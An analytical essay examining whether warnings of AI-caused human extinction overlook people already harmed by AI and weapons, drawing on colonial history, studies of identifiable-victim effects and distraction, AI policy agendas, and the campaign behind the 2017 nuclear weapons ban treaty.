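In 2017 the American journalist David Wallace-Wells ended a bleak essay on climate change with the hope that "we will find a way to engineer our way out of it". In *Extinction*, Theriault and Mitchell (2020) noted that he never said who "we" were. They thought he almost certainly meant modern Western people, who could enjoy the thrill of imagining the end while expecting to survive it. In their view, stories that make all humanity an "undifferentiated victim" hide large differences in who suffers and who is responsible.

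Mitchell and Chaudhury took this criticism further and got into a dispute about what the American economist Robin Hanson had meant. In a 2008 book on global catastrophes, Hanson had suggested stocking underground refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. If a disaster killed everyone else, they would know how to live without industry and could begin to slowly rebuild it. Hanson wrote that they would have to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully in the refuge". Mitchell and Chaudhury said that he was "quite literally" proposing to imprison and enslave people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate.

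Hanson replied on his blog that he had meant to hire these people, with their consent, and that he did not much care about their race or that of their descendants. He also asked how repopulating the world with people of colour could promote whiteness.

Hanson's reply to the charge of enslavement is more convincing than the charge. "Disciplined enough to wait" most naturally describes patience, and he had also suggested rotating people in and out of the refuge. But a weaker version of the criticism still holds. His plan includes foragers for a skill that would help restart the path to industrial society, and the passage he quotes doesn't address whether they would want to take that path again. They could be included in a plan to save humanity without having any say in what it is meant to save.

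The obvious objection to this complaint about "we" is that extinction would also kill people who are already targeted. Taken literally, a warning on behalf of humanity covers a family in Gaza as much as a philosopher in Oxford.

Critics can reply that the same danger may deserve a different priority for different people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman in a bombed city has a 2 percent chance of dying in an air strike this year and that the chance of human extinction this year is 0.1 percent. Extinction then makes up about a twentieth of her risk from the two dangers, but all of that risk for a diplomat in Geneva whom nobody is bombing. The woman still gains if the risk of extinction falls, but she has good reason to object if the diplomat tells her that extinction is the main danger "we" face.

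Khlaaf and West describe how risk analysis distinguishes individual risk, the yearly chance that a single person will die, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Extinction is the extreme case of societal risk, while the woman's complaint is about individual risk. Starr thought that democracies considered both kinds of risk, and that autocratic and military organisations gave too much weight to societal risk in order to protect their regimes. A government that ranked dangers only by the size of the worst event would neglect her, even if it had no prejudice against her.

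Another objection is that some people in the South themselves fear a common catastrophe. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) reviewed 150 studies and listed existential risk as a concern only for Western countries. For Africa it listed job losses, inequality and dependence on Western technology, and for Latin America privacy and government surveillance. This is weak evidence against the objection, because Frimpong could search only in English and classified what scholars and institutions had written instead of asking people what they feared. He also complains that this literature mostly reflects Western views.

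*The Ends of the World*, a book first published in Brazil in 2014, quotes a warning from Davi Kopenawa, a leader of the Yanomami people of the Amazon. Kopenawa said that white people are not afraid of being crushed by the falling sky, but that "one day they may fear that as much as we do!" Although he was not talking about AI, he described fear of a general catastrophe as something his people felt and white people lacked, which is almost the reverse of Mitchell and Chaudhury's account. Owuamanam also moves from the danger to Africa to a danger to everyone, warning that humanity may lose oversight of its own weapons.

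Critics can accept these examples and keep their complaint, which is also about who gets to speak. Owuamanam writes that voices from the South are "often discussed but barely listened to". He points to regional declarations from the Caribbean, Latin America and West Africa that call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. If people from those regions helped write a warning about extinction and choose its demands, its "we" would be much less open to criticism. The woman in the bombed city might still put the air strikes first.

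### Worlds that have already ended

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, argues that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. Theriault and Mitchell cite him on how centuries of colonial occupation destroyed plants and animals that whole ways of life depended on. In an essay on science fiction, Whyte notes that novels about climate change set rationing, unrest and ruined landscapes in the future. A.J. Hudson writes more bitterly in *The End of the World, for Whom?* that fear of a coming apocalypse "only reminds those with broken worlds of how forgotten they are".

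These writers write about ecology and climate, but Owuamanam applies a similar history to weapons. In the First Matabele War of 1893, in what is now Zimbabwe, forces with the Maxim gun, an early machine gun, fought people armed with spears and shields. He says such inequality in arms led to massacres across Africa and helped sustain a century of domination. He calls autonomous weapons the gun's "digital descendant" because they would again let one side kill at little risk to itself.

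The end of a people's world still differs from the end of the species. Whyte can write about his ancestors because they had descendants. Theriault and Mitchell themselves object to stories that treat the disappearance of Indigenous peoples as inevitable, and they stress how communities have survived and recovered. Human extinction would leave no community to recover. Colonial history therefore doesn't show that extinction has a precedent, or that it would be no worse than what has already happened.

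Colonial history shows what a catastrophe can destroy without threatening the species. Humanity recovered, in Nick Bostrom's sense, from the conquest of the Americas, but many of the peoples who lived there did not. This history also makes the destruction of a society by a technologically superior power seem less speculative. People who warn about superintelligent machines and people who cite the Maxim gun could use the same evidence, although they would draw different conclusions about whom to fear.

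### Stretching the word "existential"

Singh and Vale try to connect present harm to existential risk by broadening what counts as existential. They start from the sound point, made by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, that disaster depends on exposure and vulnerability as well as on the hazard. An earthquake that cracks walls in one city may level another with weaker buildings. Singh and Vale infer that several lesser harms could together produce "existentially adverse outcomes" for a vulnerable population, even without superintelligence.

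Their examples go beyond weapons. They fear that automation will move work from poor countries back to rich ones, and mention call centres in the Philippines. They quote a news report that chatbots and AI, which were used less than 10 percent of the time before the pandemic, had come to be used almost 25 percent of the time and could reach 35 percent by the end of 2021. They argue that workers who lose their income where there is little public support may struggle to survive. They also cite the mining of raw materials for AI and the dumping of electronic waste.

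All these harms may be serious, but calling them existential is confusing. If the term also covers mass unemployment, people will need another word for human extinction. Using the term this broadly is also a problem for victims of military AI, because it puts a family killed in an air strike in the same category as call-centre staff who lose their jobs.

Singh and Vale have a partial answer in one of Bostrom's own categories, "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They argue that a world with advanced AI, ecological collapse and widespread misery in vulnerable populations should qualify. It could if the misery were permanent, but they show only that present arrangements are unjust and might get worse, not that nobody could ever change them.

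Owuamanam comes closer to claiming permanence when he warns that the rich could kill the poor by machine "without end" and harden inequality into "something close to a caste of nations". That might count as the permanent dystopia in Toby Ord's definition. But Owuamanam also predicts that the gap between those who have the weapons and those who do not "will not hold for long", because autonomous weapons will spread as drones did. These predictions cannot both be right, because if dozens of countries and armed groups had such weapons, the world might be terrible, but the powerful could no longer kill at no risk to themselves.

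Critics may understandably still want to use the word "existential" because it brings attention and authority, but using it for that reason tends to reinforce the view that a harm must be existential before it deserves priority. Bostrom's phrase for the danger to a persecuted group, "a local terminal risk", is more precise. A campaign against AI-assisted force could say that a particular people's survival is in danger, where the evidence supports it, without also claiming that humanity's future depends on it.

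### What the word "AI" hides

The 2023 statement warned of "extinction from AI" without saying who would build, fund or use the AI. An abstract in Society and Space's *Racialization and Racism* similarly argues that, in writing about ecological disaster, images of apocalypse "evade specific culpability when they imagine a universal human frailty". Singh and Vale apply this reasoning to AI, saying that people who warn of superintelligence present its development as beyond human control when profit-seeking companies are behind it.

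Other critics name specific companies and states. Acheson cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, won about $28 billion from military budgets between 2018 and 2022. Owuamanam notes that the United States, China and Russia accounted for just over half of the world's military spending in 2025. He adds that the states building autonomous weapons have used the consensus rule in Geneva to block negotiations.

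Gebru and Torres suggest why the builders are overlooked. A company that promises safe AI for the benefit of humanity makes no promise to any particular person or group who could sue it or cancel a contract. This part of their argument is the most relevant to the charge of erasure. Their claim about eugenics is less relevant, because a warning can have disreputable origins and still be true. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes TESCREAL as a loosely connected group of beliefs and questions whether the label is informative. Such a loose label is certainly a poor guide to why a particular computer scientist or diplomat fears extinction.

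Humanitarian campaigns also tend to name the weapon instead of its users. The name "Stop Killer Robots" does not mention any army or manufacturer. Even the Convention on Cluster Munitions does not make the country that dropped the bombs chiefly responsible for helping the victims. This can be useful, since a government may find it easier to give up a weapon if it does not first have to admit to a crime. But because humanitarian campaigns leave out the culprits too, it is unfair to criticise extinction framing alone for doing so. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone also has an obvious reason to name the few companies building it.

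Armies are easier to overlook because many warnings of extinction concern a machine that escapes human control. The usual remedy is to make AI do what people intend, which does little to protect someone whom those people intend to kill. If Lavender correctly identified a militant and an officer then chose to bomb him at home, software that followed human intentions more closely would not have saved his children. Acheson quotes the writer Dan McQuillan, who thinks AI weapons are dangerous "not because AI is all-powerful" but because the technology works badly. His argument covers the deaths of people whom the software misidentifies, but it also leaves out the militant's children.

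According to Owuamanam, Pope Leo XIV raises the missing question in his encyclical of May 2026 when he asks whose values people would align AI with. Some researchers who worry about extinction also worry about who will control advanced AI, so a concern with extinction need not exclude this question. But anyone who describes the danger only as a loss of human control will miss cases in which people use AI they control to harm others.

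## What the evidence shows about victims, extinction and public attention

Campaigners who bring survivors to negotiations assume that listeners respond more to a person than to a statistic. Critics who say that extinction warnings erase victims assume that worry about extinction takes attention away from people already harmed. Researchers have tested versions of both assumptions, mostly on members of the public in the United States and Britain.

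### A photograph of one child

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports four experiments at a university in Pennsylvania. The researchers paid people five dollars, in one-dollar bills, to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and a short description of a little girl. Others gave statistics about hunger in Africa, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Participants sealed any donation in an envelope, and the money went to the charity.

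Half of the 121 people in the first experiment began by reading a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Those who hadn't read the lesson gave an average of $2.83 to the girl and $1.17 in response to the statistics. Those who had read it gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson narrowed the gap mainly by reducing donations to the girl.

The later experiments had similar results. A letter that combined the girl with the statistics raised an average of $1.43 per person, against $2.38 for the girl alone. People who had just done arithmetic gave her about half as much as people who had just answered questions about their feelings. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for an identified victim without creating sympathy for unidentified ones.

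These were real donations, which are better evidence than what people say they would give. But the groups were small, with only about 30 people in each condition of the first experiment. The explanation also has less support than the donation figures. People who saw the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, although their feelings were more closely related to how much they gave.

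### Larger studies find little or nothing

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results on identifiable victims. They found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered, which explains about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The effect seemed reliable mainly for a single victim, and in cases such as a photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the need.

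Even 0.05 may be too high. The three largest studies in the set found almost no effect, and one of them had 12,802 participants. Maier and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data and found signs of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. Their corrected estimate was 0.002, which is practically zero.

Maier and colleagues also tried to repeat the work of Small and colleagues and found no identifiable victim effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists this as the only attempt and records it as failed. Another team repeated a well-known experiment about donating to sick children with 1,835 Americans. Naming and showing the children made no difference to hypothetical donations, and neither did the number of children, one or eight.

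Some researchers have studied the number of victims separately from whether they are identifiable. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, reports evidence of "compassion fade", a tendency to offer less help to a large group than to one person with the same needs. If this holds, it is a problem for appeals on behalf of eight billion people. But the failed replication with the sick children also tested group size, so this finding is in doubt too.

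### Donors and diplomats

Participants in these experiments read about a stranger for a few minutes and then decided whether to give away a few dollars. The Ban Advocates in Dublin met delegations repeatedly, answered their questions and asked them to change a legal text. They could also ask diplomats in person whether they still wanted a transition period. The experiments didn't test that kind of sustained contact, so their results don't prove that survivors' testimony is ineffective in a campaign.

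Diplomats also act on instructions from their governments. One who is moved to tears may still vote as instructed, unless the experience leads them to ask for new instructions or interpret the existing ones more generously. A donation experiment can't measure that step, because donors decide for themselves.

If the original findings were correct, they would pose another problem for campaigners. Diplomats deliberate as part of their job, and the cluster munition campaign presented casualty figures alongside survivors, much like the combined letter that raised less money. But campaigners in Dublin needed the figures to show that civilian deaths were not isolated accidents, whereas donors to Save the Children did not need to be persuaded that hunger exists.

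Small and colleagues also suspected that deliberation could sometimes help victims. They wrote that people often feel little immediate sympathy for those from another country, race or class, but may decide that those people deserve help after thinking about their plight. This conjecture matters for families who are bombed with the help of targeting software and live far from the officials who write the rules. If it is correct, it would be a reason to prefer patient argument to a single moving speech.

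The experiments therefore undermine a popular scientific explanation for why the landmine and cluster munition campaigns succeeded. They do not affect the historical evidence, including evidence of survivors' influence on victim assistance in the Mine Ban Treaty.

### How bad people think extinction is

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) based an experiment on Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, near-extinction and extinction. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit had used 99 percent, but the researchers lowered the figure to make recovery seem more plausible.

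Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or between 80 percent dead and everyone dead. Those who chose the second treated extinction as uniquely bad. The researchers changed the wording for some groups to see what affected the answer.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
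|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people, no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The three samples had 1,251, 855 and 196 people. Most members of the public therefore disagreed with Parfit, as he had expected. Schubert and colleagues think people concentrate on the deaths and suffering of the catastrophe itself, in which case killing 80 percent is already most of the harm. That would explain why more people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when nobody died and people merely became unable to have children. (In the American sample, the result for sterility fell just short of statistical significance.)

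The percentages leave out participants who ranked the outcomes in some other order. With them included, the reminder still doubles the British share, from 19 to 39 percent. A more serious weakness is that the reminder stated outright that humanity would have no future if everyone died, which may have hinted at the answer. The highest figures also depended on telling participants that the future would have no wars, crime or depression, which AI campaigners cannot promise.

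The researchers also questioned 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, mostly reached through the effective altruism movement. Of those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad without being prompted. The group was small and self-selected, but its answers differed greatly from the public's. People who devote themselves to preventing extinction may mean something different by the word than their audience does.

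The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement does not remind readers of future generations. Many readers probably took "extinction" to mean that vast numbers of people, including themselves, would die. If so, the public largely understands extinction framing as an appeal about victims, even though the philosophical case for giving extinction special weight rests on the future it would prevent.

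### A priority among others

People can think human extinction is bad without making its prevention their top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 63 percent agreed. When another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

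The two samples were surveyed almost two years apart, so other differences could explain some of the gap. But the most likely reason is that people can agree with a statement without giving anything up, whereas ranking one issue higher means ranking another lower.

People ranked extinction low even though they thought it possible. The median American in the first sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and the median respondent in a sample of 143 people in China put it at 15 percent. Asked how likely it would have to be to deserve first place, the Americans gave a median of 30 percent and the respondents in China gave a median of 40 percent.

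Coleman and colleagues tried twice to change these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people, to make the scale of extinction more obvious. This lowered the median probability they thought would justify putting extinction first from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But when asked to divide limited resources between extinction and present problems such as healthcare and homelessness, they answered much like the other participants.

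In another experiment, with 568 people, some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value calculations. The training did not raise the priority they gave to extinction either, but it lowered their median estimate of its likelihood to 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among those without training. Advocates who rely on multiplying large numbers by small chances are therefore unlikely to win over the public with that calculation.

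These results are evidence against the fear that talk of extinction makes ordinary people forget the poor or the sick. They are less informative about people harmed in war, because the ranked list did not include armed conflict or weapons.

### Do extinction headlines reduce concern about present harm?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were half American and half British.

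One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

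The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Testing the distraction claim requires comparing the figures for immediate harms with those of the control group.

| Change in ratings of immediate harms after extinction headlines | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
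| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (scale of 1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one figure, the fall of 0.42, is negative, whereas all of them should be if extinction headlines distracted people. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, only the first figure, an increase, stayed statistically significant, though the fall came very close.

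In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, as the critics had predicted. The third experiment was run partly to check such results, and the fall did not recur. Its results, worked back from the published figures, are hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. However, participants in the second experiment rated one immediate harm each, while those in the third rated all of them, which may have encouraged more careful comparison.

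There is therefore fairly strong evidence that reading a few extinction headlines does not make people care much less about present harms in general. Hoes put this cautiously in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

One limitation is that participants could give every danger a high score. Coleman's results show how much answers can change when people have to choose. The first two experiments asked people to rank dangers, but the article's verdict on the distraction claim rests on the separate ratings. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about as highly as that of immediate harms, which is strange if they were weighing human extinction against biased software. They may have been expressing general concern more than comparing dangers.

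The other limitation is that the article discusses bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses, which could all affect the participants or people they know, but not air strikes or targeting software. Americans who still worry about losing their jobs after reading about extinction may never think about a family in Gaza.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. But the alternative they propose is to talk about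 harm close to the listener, which gives little support to a campaign that asks people to care about strangers in another country.

### What headlines cannot test

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds it largely unsupported. The paper relies partly on Grunewald (2023), who argued that policymakers and the public had not ignored current harms as interest in existential risk grew, and that in some cases attention to current harms had increased too.

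Even if attention to present harms and to extinction rose together, that would not settle whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Public interest in every aspect of AI grew after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so present harms may have received more attention than before but less than they would have if nobody had been talking about extinction. Present harms also vary, so coverage of deepfakes could double while coverage of AI-assisted targeting stayed the same.

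*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) usefully distinguishes between individuals and institutions. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against a simple claim about individuals, and agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

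The difference matters because institutions have limited space and money. A reader can worry about both extinction and air strikes, but an editor with room for one story about AI has to choose. In the experiment, the researchers made that choice for the participants by giving them the headlines. A foundation can't give the same $10 million to both research on runaway AI and a group that records civilian casualties. If its trustees became more worried about extinction, the group could lose its grant even if they were still just as worried about casualties.

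A few minutes of reading also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage, or of experts who repeatedly raise the same subject when advising a minister. To test the charge at this level, a researcher would have to follow actual decisions, for example by comparing the grants a foundation made before and after it took up extinction risk. Surveys of public concern are a poor substitute because the public doesn't decide who receives those grants.

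### Why official AI safety agendas leave out armies

The AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is the best-known case of critics saying that concern about extinction had skewed an agenda. Shortly before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and rights groups, published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They objected that the summit concentrated on remote existential risks and marginalised the people most affected by AI. The present harms they named included being fired by an algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and predictive policing.

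The letter is good evidence that affected groups felt excluded, and the summit's focus on the most advanced models gave them reason to. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union adopted a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models. The declaration also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, but it did not address military AI.

That omission may have had a reason other than fear of extinction. Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the Netherlands had hosted a separate summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. States might therefore have left military AI off the agenda at Bletchley even if the meeting had been entirely about AI in lending and policing. The declaration doesn't explain the omission, so the reason remains uncertain.

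The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. This excludes a drone's image-recognition software, whether an army or a farmer uses it, because the software does only one thing. The restriction would not justify leaving out a commercial language model that helps soldiers draft a list of targets.

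It is much easier to establish why the EU AI Act excludes purely military systems. Its preamble cites the special position of defence policy under the EU treaties and says public international law is the more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force, without claiming that other dangers are more urgent.

The dates support that explanation. The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, already excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement in May 2023, so the statement cannot have caused the exclusion.

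## The nuclear weapons ban, a campaign that used both appeals

Supporters of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons brought people harmed by nuclear weapons before the negotiators and also warned that these weapons could endanger human survival. No other disarmament campaign has combined the two appeals so fully, so this campaign's record is the best available test of whether they work together.

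### The manifesto of 1955

The appeal to the species is much older than the treaty. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC broadcast called "Man's Peril" in December 1954, then sought scientists' support for its warning. The resulting statement appeared on 9 July 1955 with eleven signatories, including Russell and Albert Einstein.

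Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) speaks for everyone, in part so that both sides in the Cold War would listen. Its signatories call themselves "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt" and promise to say "no single word which should appeal to one group rather than to another".

Because of that neutrality, the manifesto gives little attention to victims. It uses the Hiroshima bomb as a measure of newer bombs, one of which could be 2,500 times as powerful. It mentions Japanese fishermen because fallout from the 1954 American test at Bikini had reached their boat, which showed how far radioactive dust could spread. It does not mention the Marshall Islanders exposed to fallout from the same test. The signatories counted the loss of great cities among "the minor disasters" of a nuclear war, since the world might recover from the destruction of London,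 New York and Moscow in a few centuries. The manifesto is a strong example for critics who say that extinction framing hides people already harmed.

The signatories also saw a weakness in their appeal. They admitted that the word "mankind" feels "vague and abstract", and that people scarcely imagined the danger to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. They wanted governments to give up war itself. They would have welcomed an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, but only as a first step, since they expected both sides to start building bombs again as soon as a war broke out.

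### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Survivors of the atomic bombings, known in Japanese as hibakusha, had also addressed governments long before the ban. Senji Yamaguchi represented Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese confederation of survivors' groups, at a United Nations special session on disarmament in 1982 and spoke there, according to Jiji Press' *Hidankyo Official Calls A-Bombs Devil's Weapons in NPT Speech* (2026).

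In March 2013 Norway, which had started the cluster munition process six years earlier, hosted a conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. Mexico and Austria each hosted another in 2014. The chairs' summaries, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), show how the two appeals developed.

| Conference | States | What the summary says about victims | What it says about humanity |
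|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, March 2013 | 127 | Past use and testing had devastating effects; no mention of survivors taking part | The issue is of "fundamental significance to us all" |
| Nayarit, February 2014 | 146 | Thanks Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors for taking part | The concern is "shared by all", though the poor would suffer most |
| Vienna, December 2014 | 158 | Survivors of the bombings and victims of nuclear tests testified | A detonation "could even threaten the survival of humankind" |

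Survivors became more prominent in the summaries as the stated danger grew, which counts against the view that talk of a common danger always pushes victims aside. However, the chairs chose what to emphasise, and Austria issued the Vienna summary under its sole responsibility. That summary's last claim is also too strong as worded, because a single detonation would not threaten the species.

Governments had combined the two appeals even before survivors had a large role. In April 2013, 80 governments told members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, that the use and testing of these weapons had caused "unacceptable harm", a phrase familiar from the cluster munition talks. They also said that "the very survival of humanity" required that nobody use the weapons again.

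The shared danger also gave countries without nuclear weapons a right to act. The chairs in Oslo and Nayarit argued that no border would contain the effects of a nuclear explosion. If so, every government had a stake in the rules, not just nuclear-armed states and their rivals. After Nayarit, Johnson (2014) concluded in *Banning Nuclear Weapons* that the next stage should be "open to all and blockable by none".

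### A test survivor and a famine model

Sue Coleman-Haseldine, a Kokatha elder from South Australia, was among those who testified in Vienna. She was a small child when Britain tested nuclear weapons in South Australia, and the tests drove her family and many others from their homelands, according to the Australian branch of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). MAPW, an Australian doctors' group, says she spoke to more than 150 governments in Vienna.

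Sue Coleman-Haseldine testified again at the treaty negotiations in New York in March 2017. *Testimony by Sue Coleman-Haseldine, Nuclear Bomb Testing Survivor* (Coleman-Haseldine, 2017) begins with her birth on an Aboriginal mission in 1951 and the country where she now lives, on the edge of a desert by the sea. She says that her people "still carry on looking after our country". A casualty count would miss much of the harm she describes, which includes the loss of places and of a culture's ties to them. The Future of Life Institute, better known for its warnings about human extinction, published the testimony on its website.

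The famine research concerned people whom no bomb would hit. Ira Helfand, an American doctor with International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, published the best-known estimate of the period in his 2013 report *Nuclear Famine*. It supposed that India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities. The argument then ran in steps:

1. Burning cities would send about five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere.
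2. The soot would block sunlight and cool the Earth's surface by an average of about 1.25°C for several years.
3. American maize harvests would fall by an average of 10 percent over a decade, and Chinese rice harvests by about 21 percent in the first four years.
4. Food would become scarce and expensive for about 870 million people who were already undernourished, 300 million in countries that depended on imports, and 1.3 billion in China.

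Helfand described these groups, nearly 2.5 billion people in total, as "at risk", without predicting that all of them would die. How many starved would depend on food stocks, trade and government decisions, which climate models cannot forecast. Scientists also dispute how much soot would rise high enough to cool the planet. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated in 2018 that it would be much less than originally estimated, and climate scientists behind the original estimate challenged their assumptions about the fires.

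Even if everyone in Helfand's count had died, about two-thirds of the people then alive would have survived. The model therefore supports a warning of global catastrophe better than a warning of extinction. People who already struggle to buy food would be in the most danger and would suffer first, even thousands of kilometres from the war. Because the danger was both worldwide and unequal, this warning was easier to combine with survivors' testimony than a warning that everyone would die.

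### Both appeals in the treaty

The preamble to the *2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Centre for International Law, 2017) refers to humanity in all three of the word's usual senses. The phrase "grave implications for human survival" refers to the species, and "the security of all humanity" refers to everyone alive. The preamble also describes any use of nuclear weapons as abhorrent to "the principles of humanity", the standard of humane conduct in the Martens clause.

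Other paragraphs recognise particular groups. They acknowledge the "unacceptable suffering" of the hibakusha and the harm to people affected by nuclear tests, and mention the disproportionate effect of nuclear weapons on women and girls and of nuclear activities on Indigenous peoples. The Japan Times (2017) reported in June that negotiators had added the passage on Indigenous peoples to an earlier draft.

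Coleman-Haseldine had made a similar request in March, asking that the treaty acknowledge lasting damage "particularly for Indigenous people worldwide". Indigenous-led organisations also raised the harm from more than 2,000 test explosions in a statement to the drafters, quoted in Chatham House's *Nuclear agreement breaks new ground on inclusion* (2024), which credits the variety of participants with producing "a remarkably progressive text". The timing makes it likely that affected communities influenced the wording, but it doesn't show which of them had the most influence.

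Their concerns also shaped the treaty's duties. Article 6 requires each member to assist people under its jurisdiction who have been affected by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, including with psychological support. A member must also take "necessary and appropriate measures" to restore contaminated land under its control. Article 7 requires other members to help if they are in a position to do so. Under the same article, a member that has used or tested nuclear weapons "shall have a responsibility" to assist affected members. The Ban Advocate Dejan Dikic had wanted something similar from countries that used cluster munitions.

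So far this last duty has had little effect, because the countries that tested the weapons have not joined. Coleman-Haseldine's testimony helped to win recognition for people like her, but the treaty does not oblige Britain or Australia to do anything for her. Australia would have to join before she had any claim under Article 6, and both countries would have to join before Britain owed Australia help under Article 7 for the British tests in South Australia.

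Funding is another difficulty. Members agreed in 2023 to work towards an international trust fund for victims and contaminated land, according to *Treaty overview*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). An ninh Thủ đô's *Liên hợp quốc tổ chức hội nghị về hỗ trợ nạn nhân*, a Vietnamese news report on a UN meeting held after Nihon Hidankyo won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, still described the fund as a goal.

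### The vote and the members

On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. Adoption required the votes of two-thirds of the states present, so no single government could block it. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against. The United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty* reports the Dutch objections that the treaty conflicted with the country's NATO commitments, could not be verified and might undermine the NPT.

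Delegates used both appeals to explain their support for the ban. South Africa's representative said that voting against it would have been "a slap in the face" of the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Caribbean states spoke of the interest of all humanity. These are the reasons governments gave in public, which may differ from the reasons that persuaded them.

The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and its first Review Conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then it had 75 members and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up a majority of the world's countries. Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* counted 74 members in September 2025, so membership has almost stopped growing. None of the nine nuclear-armed states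 has joined, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) noted.

Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the Hiroshima bombing at 13, spoke at the opening on behalf of affected communities. She remembered her sister Ayako and Ayako's four-year-old child begging for water until they died. Jiji Press' *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition* reported that, in the same speech, she accused nuclear-armed states of holding the world hostage and "leading us to potential annihilation". For her the two appeals were parts of one argument, because she had seen what the weapon did and was warning that it could happen to everyone.

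### The case that the joined appeal succeeded

The treaty is the strongest evidence that combining the two appeals worked. Warnings that nuclear weapons threatened the human species had circulated since 1955, and survivors had also campaigned for decades, without producing a general ban. Once governments combined the two appeals, they had a treaty within four and a half years of the Oslo conference. Its text includes both appeals and gives states duties toward victims that no earlier nuclear treaty had contained.

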